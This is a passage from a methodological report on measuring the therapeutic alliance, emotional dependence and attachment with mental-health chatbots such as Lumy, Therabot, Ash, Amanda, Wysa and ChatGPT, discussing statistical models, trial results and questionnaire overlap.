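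Based on the published results, the individual changes had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.77, whereas measurement error of the size assumed here would produce only about 0.30. If the changes followed a bell curve, scores rose by more than 0.59 for around 16 of the 53 users and fell by more than that for around 8. Some of these changes would be noise if the true threshold is higher than 0.59. But even though the average rise was small, the alliance probably improved clearly for a fair number of users and got worse for some.

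A change that exceeds the threshold may not matter to the user, as *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults* points out about brain measurements. The user may also have started to interpret the items differently. A large drop is not a finding on its own, but it is a good reason to ask the user what happened.

### Change within a person and differences between people

Suppose two users, Cara and Dan, rate their alliance and their anxiety for three weeks:

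| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara's alliance | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Cara's anxiety | 20 | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| Dan's alliance | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Dan's anxiety | 30 | 28 | 32 | 30 |

Cara has the stronger alliance and less anxiety, so between people, a higher alliance goes with lower anxiety. But each of them rates the alliance highest in their most anxious week, perhaps because that is when they rely on the bot, so within each person a higher alliance goes with higher anxiety. Both patterns are correct, but a developer who wants to know what happens when a user's alliance improves needs the within-person one. The correlation between how much users write to Clare and their alliance with it compares different people, so it can't show whether someone feels less allied with Clare in a week when they write more than usual.

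A mixed model can estimate both effects at once:

S = a + b(A − Ā) + cĀ + u + e

S is a person's anxiety in a given week, A is their alliance that week, and Ā is their own average alliance. The coefficient b is the effect within people, and c is the effect between them. The random intercept u accounts for some people being generally more anxious than others, and e is the remaining variation. For Cara and Dan, b is 10 and c is about -8.3. A real analysis would also include the week number, in case both scores drift over time.

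Mixed models also include the scores of people who left early, whom a comparison of first and last scores would drop. Schäfer and colleagues fitted a mixed model with time as the predictor and a random intercept for each user. The WAI-SR score still rose, but the mobile Agnew score, which had risen by 0.22 among the 21 users who stayed to week 8, showed little change.

The choice of analysis can change the result a good deal. In the Swedish feedback trial, people with AI feedback ended 3.12 points worse on social anxiety than people with human feedback when the analysis included only those who completed the final questionnaire. The difference was 1.15 points in the mixed model, which used everyone's available scores.

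However, a mixed model corrects for dropout only if the recorded answers predict it. If people with low scores in week 2 tend to leave in week 3, the model can adjust for this. But if a contented user has a bad conversation the day after a questionnaire and deletes the app, the last recorded score is still high, and no analysis of the scores will reveal what happened.

### Which changed first?

Repeated scores are most useful when they show whether the alliance or the symptoms changed first. *Internet-Based Acceptance and Commitment Therapy With Interoceptive Exposure for Panic Disorder* found no significant correlation between outcome and the alliance in any single week, but patients tended to improve more when the therapist's rating of the alliance rose during treatment. That is a good reason to measure more than once, although the alliance and the symptoms changed over the same weeks,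 so either could have changed first.

A cross-lagged model addresses the order by predicting each score from both scores at the previous time:

S₂ = aS₁ + bA₁ + error

A₂ = cA₁ + dS₁ + error

If b is negative, people with a stronger alliance at time 1 have fewer symptoms at time 2 than their earlier symptoms would predict. If d is negative, people with more symptoms go on to report a weaker alliance. Both coefficients can be negative in the same data.

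The standard version compares people with each other, so a stable trait such as optimism can make one measure falsely appear to lead to another. This weakness affects the Swedish trial's finding that the alliance predicted later anxiety, and also a 2026 study of students, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were more socially anxious at the next wave, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness, but support also directly predicted less loneliness. The paper presents these results as predictions rather than causes.

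Adding random intercepts removes each person's stable level, so the lagged paths apply only to deviations from that level. They then show whether a user whose alliance is higher than usual for them has fewer symptoms than usual at the next measurement, which is much closer to what a developer wants to know. This model needs at least three rounds of scores, preferably more, from a few hundred people. Clare's 21 would be far too few.

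The gaps between rounds should also be equal. According to the timetable in the baseline report, Clare's alliance scores were about 24 and then 48 days apart, so an effect that lasts a month might show up over the first gap but not the second.

| Analysis | What it can show about order |
|---|---|
| Averages of whoever answered each time | Nothing, because the people differ |
| First and last scores of those who stayed | Whether their scores moved, but not what moved first |
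| Mixed model with time as the predictor | The average path, if recorded answers predict who leaves |
| Mixed model with same-week alliance, split into within and between | Which scores move together in one person, but not what moved first |
| Cross-lagged model | Whether people with a higher alliance than others improve later |
| Cross-lagged model with random intercepts | Whether a rise above a person's own level comes before improvement |

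Even the last of these can't prove a cause. A new job might improve someone's opinion of the bot this week and their mood next week, without one causing the other. Weekly scores also can't show an effect that comes and goes within a day.

### What a diary records that a score misses

A score can fall from 4 to 3 without showing why. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons by asking 26 students in New Zealand to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. The students took screenshots whenever a conversation affected them, added notes, and went through the screenshots in a weekly interview of 30 to 90 minutes.

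The researchers sorted each relationship into a bond, a light bond or no bond. Eighteen students felt at least a light bond with at least one of the bots. By their individual codes, eight felt it with both and ten with only one. Bonding therefore depended on the bot's behaviour and its fit with what the student wanted, not just on how readily the student bonded in general. Some liked having Woebot lead the conversation, while others felt trapped by its menus.

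Bonds often grew out of small events. One student felt that the relationship with Woebot was deepening when it brought up something from an earlier conversation. Another felt supported when a bot presented an exercise as something they would work out together. Other relationships stalled. Woebot asked one student the same mood question every day and gave the same reply to the same answer, which the student found boring and a little lonely. Some students kept using a bot with only a light bond. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be a distinct kind of relationship, real but easily disrupted, rather than a step towards a stronger one.

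Some students could identify the moment their bond with the app broke. One told Wysa about a bad mood, hoping for comfort, and received a list of hotlines. Another lost the sense of a relationship when the app's push for good store ratings became obvious. A third found Woebot comforting one day and like a teacher the next. A monthly questionnaire might record these experiences as a slightly lower bond score, or miss them if the user had got over them by then.

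The students in the diary study completed no alliance questionnaire, so we don't know how their relationships would have scored, and the researchers did not formally track change over time. The weekly interviews about the relationship may have encouraged students to believe they had one. The results also exclude eight of the 34 people who enrolled, because they withdrew or gave incomplete data. A better design would give everyone a short alliance questionnaire each week and have a random sample also keep diaries.

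### How to record a rupture

The AI therapy trial shows how easily a study can miss ruptures. Participants could flag any inappropriate response for a psychologist to review, and in four weeks nobody did. Yet when asked on a weekly form about their biggest frustration, they said the assistant forgot things and repeated itself. They may not have considered forgetting "inappropriate". A plainer question, such as "Did the bot misunderstand you, annoy you or let you down this week?", should catch more ruptures.

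If the user says yes, a few follow-up questions can turn the complaint into a usable record. This invented example is based on the student who received the hotlines:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| When it happened | Tuesday, 22:40 |
| What the user wanted | Comfort after a bad day |
| What the bot did | Sent a list of hotlines |
| Whether the user objected | No, closed the app |
| Whether the bot acknowledged the problem | No, it opened the next conversation with its usual mood question |
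| What happened next | The user came back on Friday but avoided the subject |
| Bond score before and after | 4.25 and 3.50 |

This rupture is unrepaired, even though the user came back. A rupture should count as repaired only if the user says the problem is settled or returns to the subject they had dropped. A polite "thanks anyway" isn't enough. The evaluator should also record whether the bot did anything wrong, because sending hotline numbers may be the right response to some messages, and a developer who removed every cause of friction could make the bot less safe.

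Researchers can find further cases by reading the transcript around any drop larger than the detectable change, or around passages that an automated rater flags. They still need to ask users who have stopped why they left, because ruptures may most often end with the user leaving. One question sent after a week of inactivity, with "I got what I needed" and "It let me down" among the answers, would separate two groups that look identical in a usage log and were probably both among Clare's 295 early leavers.

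## Testing whether a stronger alliance brings benefit

Even if users' alliance with a chatbot grows over the weeks, they may not benefit from it. An evaluator can ask whether alliance at one time predicts how people are doing later, after allowing for how unwell they were at the start and how much they expected to gain. A developer will also want to know whether users would benefit more if the chatbot were changed to strengthen the alliance.

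Finding out whether a stronger alliance would help users requires an experiment. A handful of chatbot studies have tested whether alliance predicts later benefit, which requires only two questionnaires given some time apart.

### Alliance and distress in CanRelax

The CanRelax app teaches relaxation and mindfulness to people with cancer. Users choose among seven exercises, and every two weeks they decide how many to practise. A scripted agent called Lumy coaches them once a week. Schläpfer and colleagues designed Lumy to build a bond with users, so it uses their nicknames, celebrates their progress and adapts to what they said before.

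Users rated the alliance in week 4. The bond items were about Lumy, and the task and goal items were about the app. In week 10 they completed a questionnaire on anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 45. Among the 117 people with complete data, average distress fell from 16.2 at the start to 11.9.

The researchers then calculated partial correlations. This amounts to predicting each person's alliance and final distress from their starting distress, age, sex and expectations, then correlating the prediction errors. A negative correlation means that people with a stronger alliance than predicted tended to end up less distressed than predicted.

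| | Mean in week 4 (1 to 5) | Partial correlation with distress in week 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.43 | -0.18 | -0.35 to 0.00 |
| Task | 2.79 | -0.20 | -0.37 to -0.01 |
| Goal | 3.46 | -0.19 | -0.37 to -0.01 |
| Bond | 4.04 | -0.10 | -0.27 to 0.09 |

The result for the total score is on the edge of statistical significance. A user whose alliance was one standard deviation stronger than predicted ended up about 1 point less distressed on the 45-point scale. Schläpfer and colleagues attribute about 5% of the changes in distress to the alliance, but squaring -0.18 gives only about 3%. The only significant correlation that squares to about 5% is the task correlation of -0.22 among the 98 women.

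Although the data come from a randomized trial, the result is observational because the researchers did not assign users to a strong or weak alliance. They randomly assigned distressed people to get the app at once or to wait for it, and the alliance analysis pools both groups with a third group of less distressed users.

A bigger weakness is that 160 of the 277 available datasets lacked the follow-up data needed for the analysis. People with and without these data were similar in age and distress at the start, but they may still have come to feel differently about Lumy.

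### Why the bond predicts less than tasks and goals

CanRelax users gave their highest ratings to the part of the alliance that least predicted their distress. The 2026 meta-analysis of internet-based treatment found the same order. Schläpfer and colleagues cite studies that also found tasks to be the strongest predictor in unguided programs, which have no human helper.

CanRelax alone is weak evidence for this order. Judging from the published standard deviations, the three subscales correlate at about .6 on average. With that correlation and 117 people, the 0.10 gap between the task and bond correlations has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could easily have produced it. The main evidence is the meta-analysis, which covers mostly programs with some human support.

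A ceiling effect probably did little to hide any link between bond and distress, although Schläpfer and colleagues suggest it may have hidden one. At least a quarter of users gave the top answer to all four bond items, so the form could not show differences between them. But if users' true bond levels follow a bell curve and the form cuts off the top quarter, a correlation shrinks by only about 5%, for example from -0.106 to -0.10. Even with the ceiling, bond scores varied more than task and goal scores.

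They also suggest that early improvement may strengthen the bond, rather than the bond causing later improvement. This may be true, but it does not explain a weak correlation. People who improve early usually end up less distressed, so if early improvement strengthened the bond, bond scores should predict final distress fairly well, even if the bond had no effect.

A more worrying explanation is that the task items partly measure early improvement. Someone who agrees in week 4 that the exercises give them new ways of looking at their problem is partly reporting that the treatment is already working. Task scores can therefore predict recovery even if better agreement on tasks wouldn't speed it up.

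A chatbot's warmth may also vary too little between users to explain why some improve and others don't. An analysis of transcripts from Ash, a chatbot built on a large language model, found empathic validation in 97% of conversation segments but collaborative work, such as inviting users to take more control of their treatment, in only 52%. If every user gets plenty of validation, differences in bond scores may mostly reflect how readily each user bonds. Nobody has yet tested whether the collaborative work explains differences in benefit.

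### The Therabot trial did not test the link

The trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College, was better suited than the CanRelax trial to showing that the chatbot works, but its researchers did not use the alliance scores to predict who improved. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list.

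Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes significant improvements in symptoms and a level of trust comparable to that with a human professional. The average alliance score was 3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.27. These findings don't show that the alliance produced the improvement, because a trial with a waiting list tests the combined effect of everything in the intervention, including the exercises, the daily prompts and the attention. The two groups' alliance scores can't be compared either, since people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate.

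Schläpfer and colleagues point out that the Therabot researchers had the data to test the link between alliance and benefit but did not test it. The wide spread of scores would have helped such a test. With the 106 people who used Therabot, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .27, roughly the size found in human therapy. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of .18, as in CanRelax, a test would need about 240 people. Outsiders can't easily collect the missing data because Therabot was still available only in approved research studies in August 2026, according to Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

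### What the Ash studies add

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash. Higher user ratings of the alliance in week 2 predicted less depression and anxiety in week 6. The alliance accounted for 9% of the variance in depression and 11% in anxiety, about three times the CanRelax figure. If the published coefficient refers to the sum of all 12 items, a user who chose one option higher on every item would score about 1.9 points lower on a 27-point depression scale.

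This is encouraging, but the study had no control group, and some of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks, though some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. In Hlynsson and colleagues' AI therapy trial, even people on the waiting list improved by about half a standard deviation. Ash users who were recovering on their own might well have partly credited the chatbot.

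The Ash data could help test this. Users also completed the depression and anxiety forms in week 2, so researchers could check whether the alliance predicts change after that point. If the link disappears once they adjust for improvement in the first two weeks, the alliance score was mostly a sign that people already felt better.

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) examined less specialised outcomes in 1,284 Ash users over four weeks, again without a control group. Slingshot AI employed three of the four researchers. The team measured the alliance with one item about working towards agreed goals, and the average score rose from 3.38 to 3.64 out of 5. Sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life also improved a little.

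These people used Ash unusually heavily. They opened it on about 18 of the 28 days and spent an average of 53 hours in it, though some of that was probably idle time with the app open. The study included only users who answered the questionnaires both at the start and in week 4, so its results don't cover people who lost interest.

The main analysis treated alliance as a result of use rather than a cause of benefit. People who used Ash on more days had a slightly stronger alliance in week 4 and reported slightly better lives, even after adjustment for their first answers. People who wrote more messages also had a stronger alliance, but their sleep, relationships and satisfaction were no better. So a developer could probably raise both message counts and alliance scores without making users better off.

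Two further trials tested whether the alliance predicts outcomes. In the social anxiety trial, Hlynsson and colleagues found that a stronger alliance was associated with less anxiety after treatment, with a moderate effect (d = 0.60, p = .09). The analysis included only 38 people and could reliably detect only effects at least twice as large. The paper calls this an "early" alliance, but users rated it in the last week of treatment, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the stronger alliance or the lower anxiety came first.

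The other trial compared a conversational AI platform with face-to-face group therapy for distressed university students. After 12 weeks, the AI group had lower anxiety scores. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students with a stronger alliance used the platform more, and that the alliance was indirectly linked to improvement. If greater use explains this link, a good alliance may help by encouraging people to keep doing their exercises. But Van Swearingen and colleagues found that use also predicts the later alliance. Someone with more free time might use the app more, come to like it and feel better, even if the alliance had no effect.

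### A writing exercise did about as well as Amanda

Amanda is a version of GPT-4o instructed to act as a relationship therapist. It asks one question at a time, reflects back what the user has said, and gives no advice until it and the user have exchanged at least ten messages. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people with a relationship problem to one session with Amanda or to a writing exercise of similar length. In the exercise, participants described a recent conflict and then looked at it as a neutral outsider would. The final sample included 258 people.

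Users of the chatbot Amanda rated their alliance with it at 4.75 out of 6. The writing group had no chatbot to form an alliance with, yet the two groups improved about equally. Of 14 outcomes, 13 improved over the following two weeks, including relationship satisfaction and confidence about the problem. Immediately after the session, Amanda's users did better on one communication pattern, in which one partner makes demands and the other withdraws. The writing group reported less distress about the issue overall.

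So people can benefit just as much without an alliance, at least from a single session. The alliance with Amanda may still have helped. Writing may work by changing how someone sees a conflict and Amanda by making them feel supported, and the two could happen to work equally well. The trial also had no untreated group, so the passage of time may explain some of the improvement in both groups. With about 129 people in each group, the trial could have missed differences of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

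The alliance score is probably a little too high. Vowels and colleagues excluded people who did not finish their conversation with Amanda, and some of them may have stopped because they disliked it.

A comparison like this is still much more informative than one with a waiting list, because both groups spend half an hour thinking about their problem. But few chatbot trials can use it to study the alliance. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, notes that most of the trials it covers did not measure the alliance directly. One trial that did found a stronger alliance with a chatbot called XiaoE than with an e-book. However, a chatbot differs from a book in so many ways that a difference in benefit would not show that the alliance was responsible.

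### Do Wysa users benefit more when they feel close to it?

A study of feedback from about 4,000 Wysa users seems to contradict the finding that the bond matters least. The University of Sussex announced the study on 10 December in Welstead's *AI therapy works best when you feel emotionally close to your chatbot* (2025), which reported that therapy was "more successful" when users developed emotional intimacy. Eight days later, the university published a revised version, Welstead's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (2025), which states more cautiously that people "experience positive changes in their wellbeing" when they develop this intimacy.

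The researchers describe a loop in which a user tells Wysa something personal, then feels grateful, safe and free from judgement. This can lead to more self-confidence or energy, and the user goes on to disclose more. Over time, some users come to call the app a friend, a therapist or occasionally a partner.

This is a plausible account of how closeness might help, and it has more detail than any correlation. But "works best" implies a comparison, which would require researchers to measure closeness first and well-being later, then compare close users with distant ones who started out equally unwell. User feedback mostly describes closeness and benefit together, after both have happened. Someone who felt better for other reasons could write the same grateful message, and users who got help from an exercise without feeling anything for Wysa may have had less reason to write.

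The two sets of findings can both be true. Feeling safe may let some people talk about a problem at all, while differences in bond may add little among people who are already talking. A study could test this by checking whether closeness predicts disclosure in the following week. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since rapport with human therapists, as rated by a language model, did not predict how much clients disclosed in the next session. For now, the Wysa study is useful for generating ideas about the bond, but it is weak evidence that a stronger bond improves results.

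### How far other explanations can account for the link

Early improvement is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The CanRelax researchers adjusted for distress at the start but not for distress in week 4, when users rated the alliance. Even modest effects of early improvement could produce their result. If early improvement correlated .40 with the alliance and .45 with final improvement, that alone would create a correlation of .18 between the alliance and final improvement. The evidence against this explanation comes mainly from human therapy, where adjusting for early change and other factors weakens the correlation between alliance and outcome only slightly, and from the Swedish trial of written feedback, where alliance predicted later anxiety but anxiety did not predict later alliance.

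Researchers could learn more by measuring both the alliance and symptoms often. *A large-scale evaluation of therapeutic alliance and symptom trajectories*, published by the care company Lyra Health, followed 14,951 clients whose care combined sessions with a human therapist and digital exercises. Clients reported symptoms every week and rated the alliance at every other session, and the researchers modelled changes in each as well as starting levels. Large chatbot companies have enough users to run a similar study.

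Hope is a weaker explanation, at least for CanRelax. People who expected more from the app did report a stronger alliance. But when the researchers adjusted for expectations, age and sex, the correlation moved from -0.15 to -0.18. If hope had produced the link, the adjustment should have weakened it. The researchers measured only what people hoped for before they started, though, and their hopes may rise sharply after a good first conversation.

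A habit of agreeing with everything can't easily explain the result either. Agreement raises the score on both the alliance form and the distress form, so a user who tends to tick the higher boxes would seem both closely allied and very distressed, which is the opposite of what CanRelax found. Generally cheerful users are a bigger problem, because they may rate Lumy highly and also report little distress.

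The effect of people leaving is less obvious. If satisfied users remain, average alliance and average benefit will both look too good, but the correlation between them may be too weak. Suppose 400 people start, with 100 in each combination of high or low alliance and improvement or none, so that the alliance makes no difference. This invented example shows who might still be there at the end:

| | Started | Remaining if disappointed users leave | Remaining if users who feel better leave unless they like the bot |
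|---|---|---|---|
| High alliance, improved | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| High alliance, not improved | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Low alliance, improved | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Low alliance, not improved | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Improved among those with a high alliance | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Improved among those with a low alliance | 50% | 86% | 33% |

In the third column, almost everyone who neither liked the bot nor improved has left. Most of the remaining people with a low alliance stayed because they were improving, so a strong alliance looks harmful. In the last column, people who felt better but did not care for the bot left because they saw no reason to continue. Their leaving lowers the improvement rate among the remaining people with a low alliance, so a strong alliance looks helpful.

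Schläpfer and colleagues think that dropout may have led them to underestimate the link, which fits the third column. But it's risky to assume the same for other chatbots, because the users who left Clare early had rated the alliance higher than those who stayed. Without knowing whether they left because they felt better, we can't tell whether their dropout would make the link look weaker or stronger than it is.

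### An experiment that changes the relationship

The best way to separate these explanations is to randomize how the chatbot behaves towards people while keeping the help the same. The 2005 study of Laura, the exercise adviser, came close to this design and found no difference in exercise between versions. But with about 34 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than the effect we should expect from friendliness.

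A better experiment would vary the bond and the working agreement separately. Half of the users would get a friendly version of the bot and half a plain but polite one. Within each group, half would agree on each week's exercise with the bot and the other half would receive one without discussion. Comparing the four groups would show whether the bond, the agreement or both together affect how much users benefit.

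To keep the help the same, one language model could write the week's exercise and explanation, and a second could add or remove small talk, sympathy and references to earlier conversations. People who don't know which version they are reading would then check that both contain the same advice. For the other comparison, each user who is assigned an exercise without discussion could get one that a similar user chose. Both users would then do the same exercises, though these would probably be a better fit for the user who chose them.

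The experiment would need a lot of people. If the friendly wording strengthens the bond by half a standard deviation, and we treat as fully causal the correlation of .12 between bond and outcome in the 2026 meta-analysis, the expected difference in benefit is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 4,400 people per version. For an equal increase in agreement on tasks, which has a correlation of .25 with outcome, the expected difference is 0.125 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 1,000 people per version. Adjusting for starting symptoms would reduce both sample sizes by about a third. An app with a large user base could recruit that many people, but a typical university trial could not.

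Users would report their expectations before starting, rate the alliance in week 2, and report their symptoms every week until week 10. Randomization should make the groups equally hopeful and equally likely to recover on their own. If many users give the bond items the highest rating, this could still hide a difference in alliance between the versions, but not a difference in symptoms. The researchers should pay everyone to complete the last questionnaire, including people who deleted the app in the first week, and analyse all users in the group they were originally assigned to.

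If the friendly version raises alliance scores but produces no change in symptoms that the experiment can detect, there is little reason to treat a higher score as a benefit. If symptoms also improve, developers have good grounds for using the friendly version, but the alliance may not be what helped. Friendly messages might instead get people to read the exercises more carefully. Researchers could investigate this by recording how many exercises people complete, but they can randomize only the behaviour meant to build the alliance, not the alliance itself.

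Some evidence already suggests that changing the delivery alone can change the relationship. The company Limbic had 30 UK adults talk with the same AI agent once by text and once by voice, and its *Voice delivery enhances the therapeutic relationship between patients and AI therapy agents* (2025) reports a better relationship by voice. Two short conversations can't show whether anyone recovers faster. Limbic justifies its interest in the alliance by stating that it accounts for roughly 30% of the variance in therapy outcomes. The large meta-analysis of human therapy estimates about 8%, and the 30% may come from reading its correlation of .28 as a percentage. A company that relies on the higher figure will expect far too much benefit from improving the alliance through voice.

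## Measuring dependence and attachment alongside the alliance

A user who gives their bond with a chatbot the highest rating may be getting good support from it, or may be unable to get through an evening without it. Alliance questionnaires can't distinguish these cases because they measure how the relationship feels, not what happens when it stops or what it has replaced. Evaluators therefore need separate measures of attachment and emotional dependence. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that being without it causes distress or the reliance harms other parts of life.

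### Why a high bond score is ambiguous

Suppose Eva and Farid both average 4.75 on the WAI-SR's bond items. Eva talks with a chatbot on Sunday evenings about the week ahead and then phones her sister. If the app is down, she tries again on Monday. Farid talks with it until two in the morning, has stopped answering his friends' messages and panics during outages. Both can truthfully give the same answers because the bond items are about being liked, respected, appreciated and cared for.

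Survey results are just as mixed. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, developed a 20-item questionnaire about emotional bonds with AI and tested it on 673 Chinese chatbot users. Bond scores correlated about equally with attachment anxiety towards the AI (.54), which includes wanting it to express commitment, and with flourishing (.53), which includes feeling more optimistic after using it. However, the flourishing items all mentioned the AI, so people may have agreed with them just because they were fond of it.

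Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2025), in *Attachment to artificial intelligence*, found similarly mixed results in five studies with 1,259 people from Singapore and the United States. Lonely, socially anxious and anxiously attached people were more likely to turn to AI when they lacked human company. Yet people with a stronger attachment to AI reported more positive feelings and greater satisfaction with life.

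A high score may also reflect the user more than the chatbot. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25. Those with more anxious attachment styles trusted ChatGPT more and were more emotionally engaged with it, for example by feeling understood. By contrast, anxiously attached clients in human therapy tend to report weaker alliances. According to PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, such people are also more likely to become emotionally attached to a chatbot, and this attachment predicts compulsive use. A chatbot could therefore have a high average bond score partly because it attracts the people it is most likely to harm.

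### Scales for attachment to AI

Two different 15-item questionnaires are called the AI Attachment Scale, so researchers who use one have to state which. Cheng and Yu's (2026) version, published in *Ergonomics*, has three factors, which are emotional support, separation distress and secure base. A secure base is a dependable figure whose presence gives a person the confidence to try new things. Cheng and Yu found the three factors in the answers of 531 people and confirmed them with another 375. Scores were higher among people with anxious attachment styles (β = 0.44) and lower among those with avoidant ones (β = -0.53).

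Separation distress is the most useful of the three for an evaluator, because a good therapy chatbot should provide emotional support and may well encourage users to try new things, so a high total score could reflect success. The other AI Attachment Scale, by Kasturiratna and Hartanto, measures emotional closeness, social substitution and normative regard. Its social substitution subscale is worth adding because a user can replace friends with a chatbot without being away from it long enough to feel distress.

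In *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, Yang and Oshio (2025) adapted scales for attachment to partners and pets into the seven-item Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). Four items, such as "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection," measure attachment anxiety, and three, such as "I prefer not to be too close to AI," measure avoidance. Users rate each item from 1 to 7.

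The evidence for the EHARS comes from small Chinese samples. In a first pilot with 56 people, 75% said they would count on AI for advice, but only 20% wanted to be with it when upset. The paper also reports that 75% used AI as a secure base, which can't be right. Nine people chose AI for one of the two secure-base questions and 22 for the other, so at most 31 of the 56 (55%) chose it for at least one.

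Yang and Oshio then tested 20 items on 63 people and kept seven. They dropped an item about the worry of becoming dependent on AI because it did not fit the two factors. The two-factor structure fitted well in a further sample of 242 people, who averaged 2.26 on anxiety and 3.95 on avoidance. Anxiety towards AI was almost unrelated to how often people used it (r = -.03), although Yang and Oshio had expected anxious users to use it more. The EHARS therefore can't replace a measure of dependence.

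The scale is also too imprecise to track change in one person. Among 108 people who answered again a month later, the two sets of anxiety scores correlated at .69. With the anxiety subscale's standard deviation of 1.26, the smallest detectable change is about 1.9 points on a seven-point scale. Some people's feelings may have changed over the month, which would make the true figure smaller.

The bonding questionnaire by Chen, Xue and colleagues has a five-item separation anxiety subscale with an internal consistency of .80. Neither the questionnaire nor the WAI-SR has reverse-scored items, so scores on the two can correlate just because some respondents tend to agree with every item.

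### Scales for dependence

Researchers often adapt dependence questionnaires from work on addiction or on unhealthy relationships between people. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, combined an affective dependence scale, an AI dependence scale, a set of items on generative AI addiction and a scale of problematic ChatGPT use. The researchers had to remove items that appeared in more than one of these measures, so measures with different names can overlap in content.

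The LLM-D12 has 12 items and measures two kinds of dependency. Instrumental dependency is reliance on the model for tasks and decisions, as in the item "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". Relationship dependency is reliance on it for company. According to *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), users answer each item from 1 to 6, and the scorer adds up the answers in each subscale. Separate scores are useful for a therapy chatbot because a user might feel no closeness to it but be unable to make a decision without asking it.

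Some of the scale's relationship items would also describe a chatbot that is working as intended. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) lists one such item, "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A widower who agrees with it may be less lonely without being dependent on the chatbot.

Wei, Chueng and Liu's *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a shorter, five-item scale intended to measure emotional dependence separately from time spent and from use for tasks. In 5,855 participants, a much larger sample than those used for the attachment scales, the items formed a single factor and worked the same way across sexes and school stages.

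### Items that could belong to either questionnaire

Similar statements can count as a good alliance on one questionnaire and as attachment or dependence on another. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides clear examples from a four-week trial with weekly questions about attachment.

| Alliance item | Similar item on another form | What the other form measures |
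|---|---|---|
| The bot appreciates me (bond) | "I felt that the AI really understands me", Kirk and colleagues | Attachment |
| I feel comfortable telling the bot what is on my mind (reworded bond) | "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI", Kirk and colleagues | Attachment |
| The same item | "I share details about my private life with it", LLM-D12 | Relationship dependency |
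| The bot cares about me even when it disapproves (bond) | Needing the AI's affection "to feel there is someone who accepts me as I am", EHARS | Attachment anxiety |
| The exercises give me new ways of looking at my problem (task) | Having used the AI's information or acted on its advice, Kirk and colleagues | Reliance |

Rewording the bond items to suit software worsens their overlap with dependence scales. No dependence scale would include an item about the bot liking the user, but when that item is reworded to be about feeling comfortable enough to confide, it is almost identical to one that counts towards the LLM-D12's dependency score.

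The EHARS item in the table differs from the alliance item in one word, "need". A person can feel accepted by a chatbot without needing it in order to feel accepted. Other items have no counterpart on an alliance form. For example, Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". An evaluator who wants to know whether the bond and dependence rise together should measure dependence with items like these and leave out the ones about confiding or feeling understood. Otherwise, the two scores will correlate partly because both scales contain the same question.

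### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials to measure dependence directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

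The participants also differed in something nobody had assigned. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ran from 1 minute to almost 28. These are the main results, adjusted for each person's first score:

| Comparison | Assigned or chosen | Emotional dependence | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Assigned | -0.07 | -0.04 | -0.03 |
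| Engaging voice rather than text | Assigned | -0.11 | -0.03 | -0.04 |
| Personal rather than free topics | Assigned | -0.06 | +0.03 | -0.03 |
| More time per day | Chosen | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.04 |

People who spent more time with ChatGPT also had less contact with other people at the end of the trial, but the trial can't show that chatbots make people lonely. Someone whose partner moved out in week two might talk to ChatGPT for longer and be lonelier in week four, without the longer conversations causing the loneliness. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this problem.

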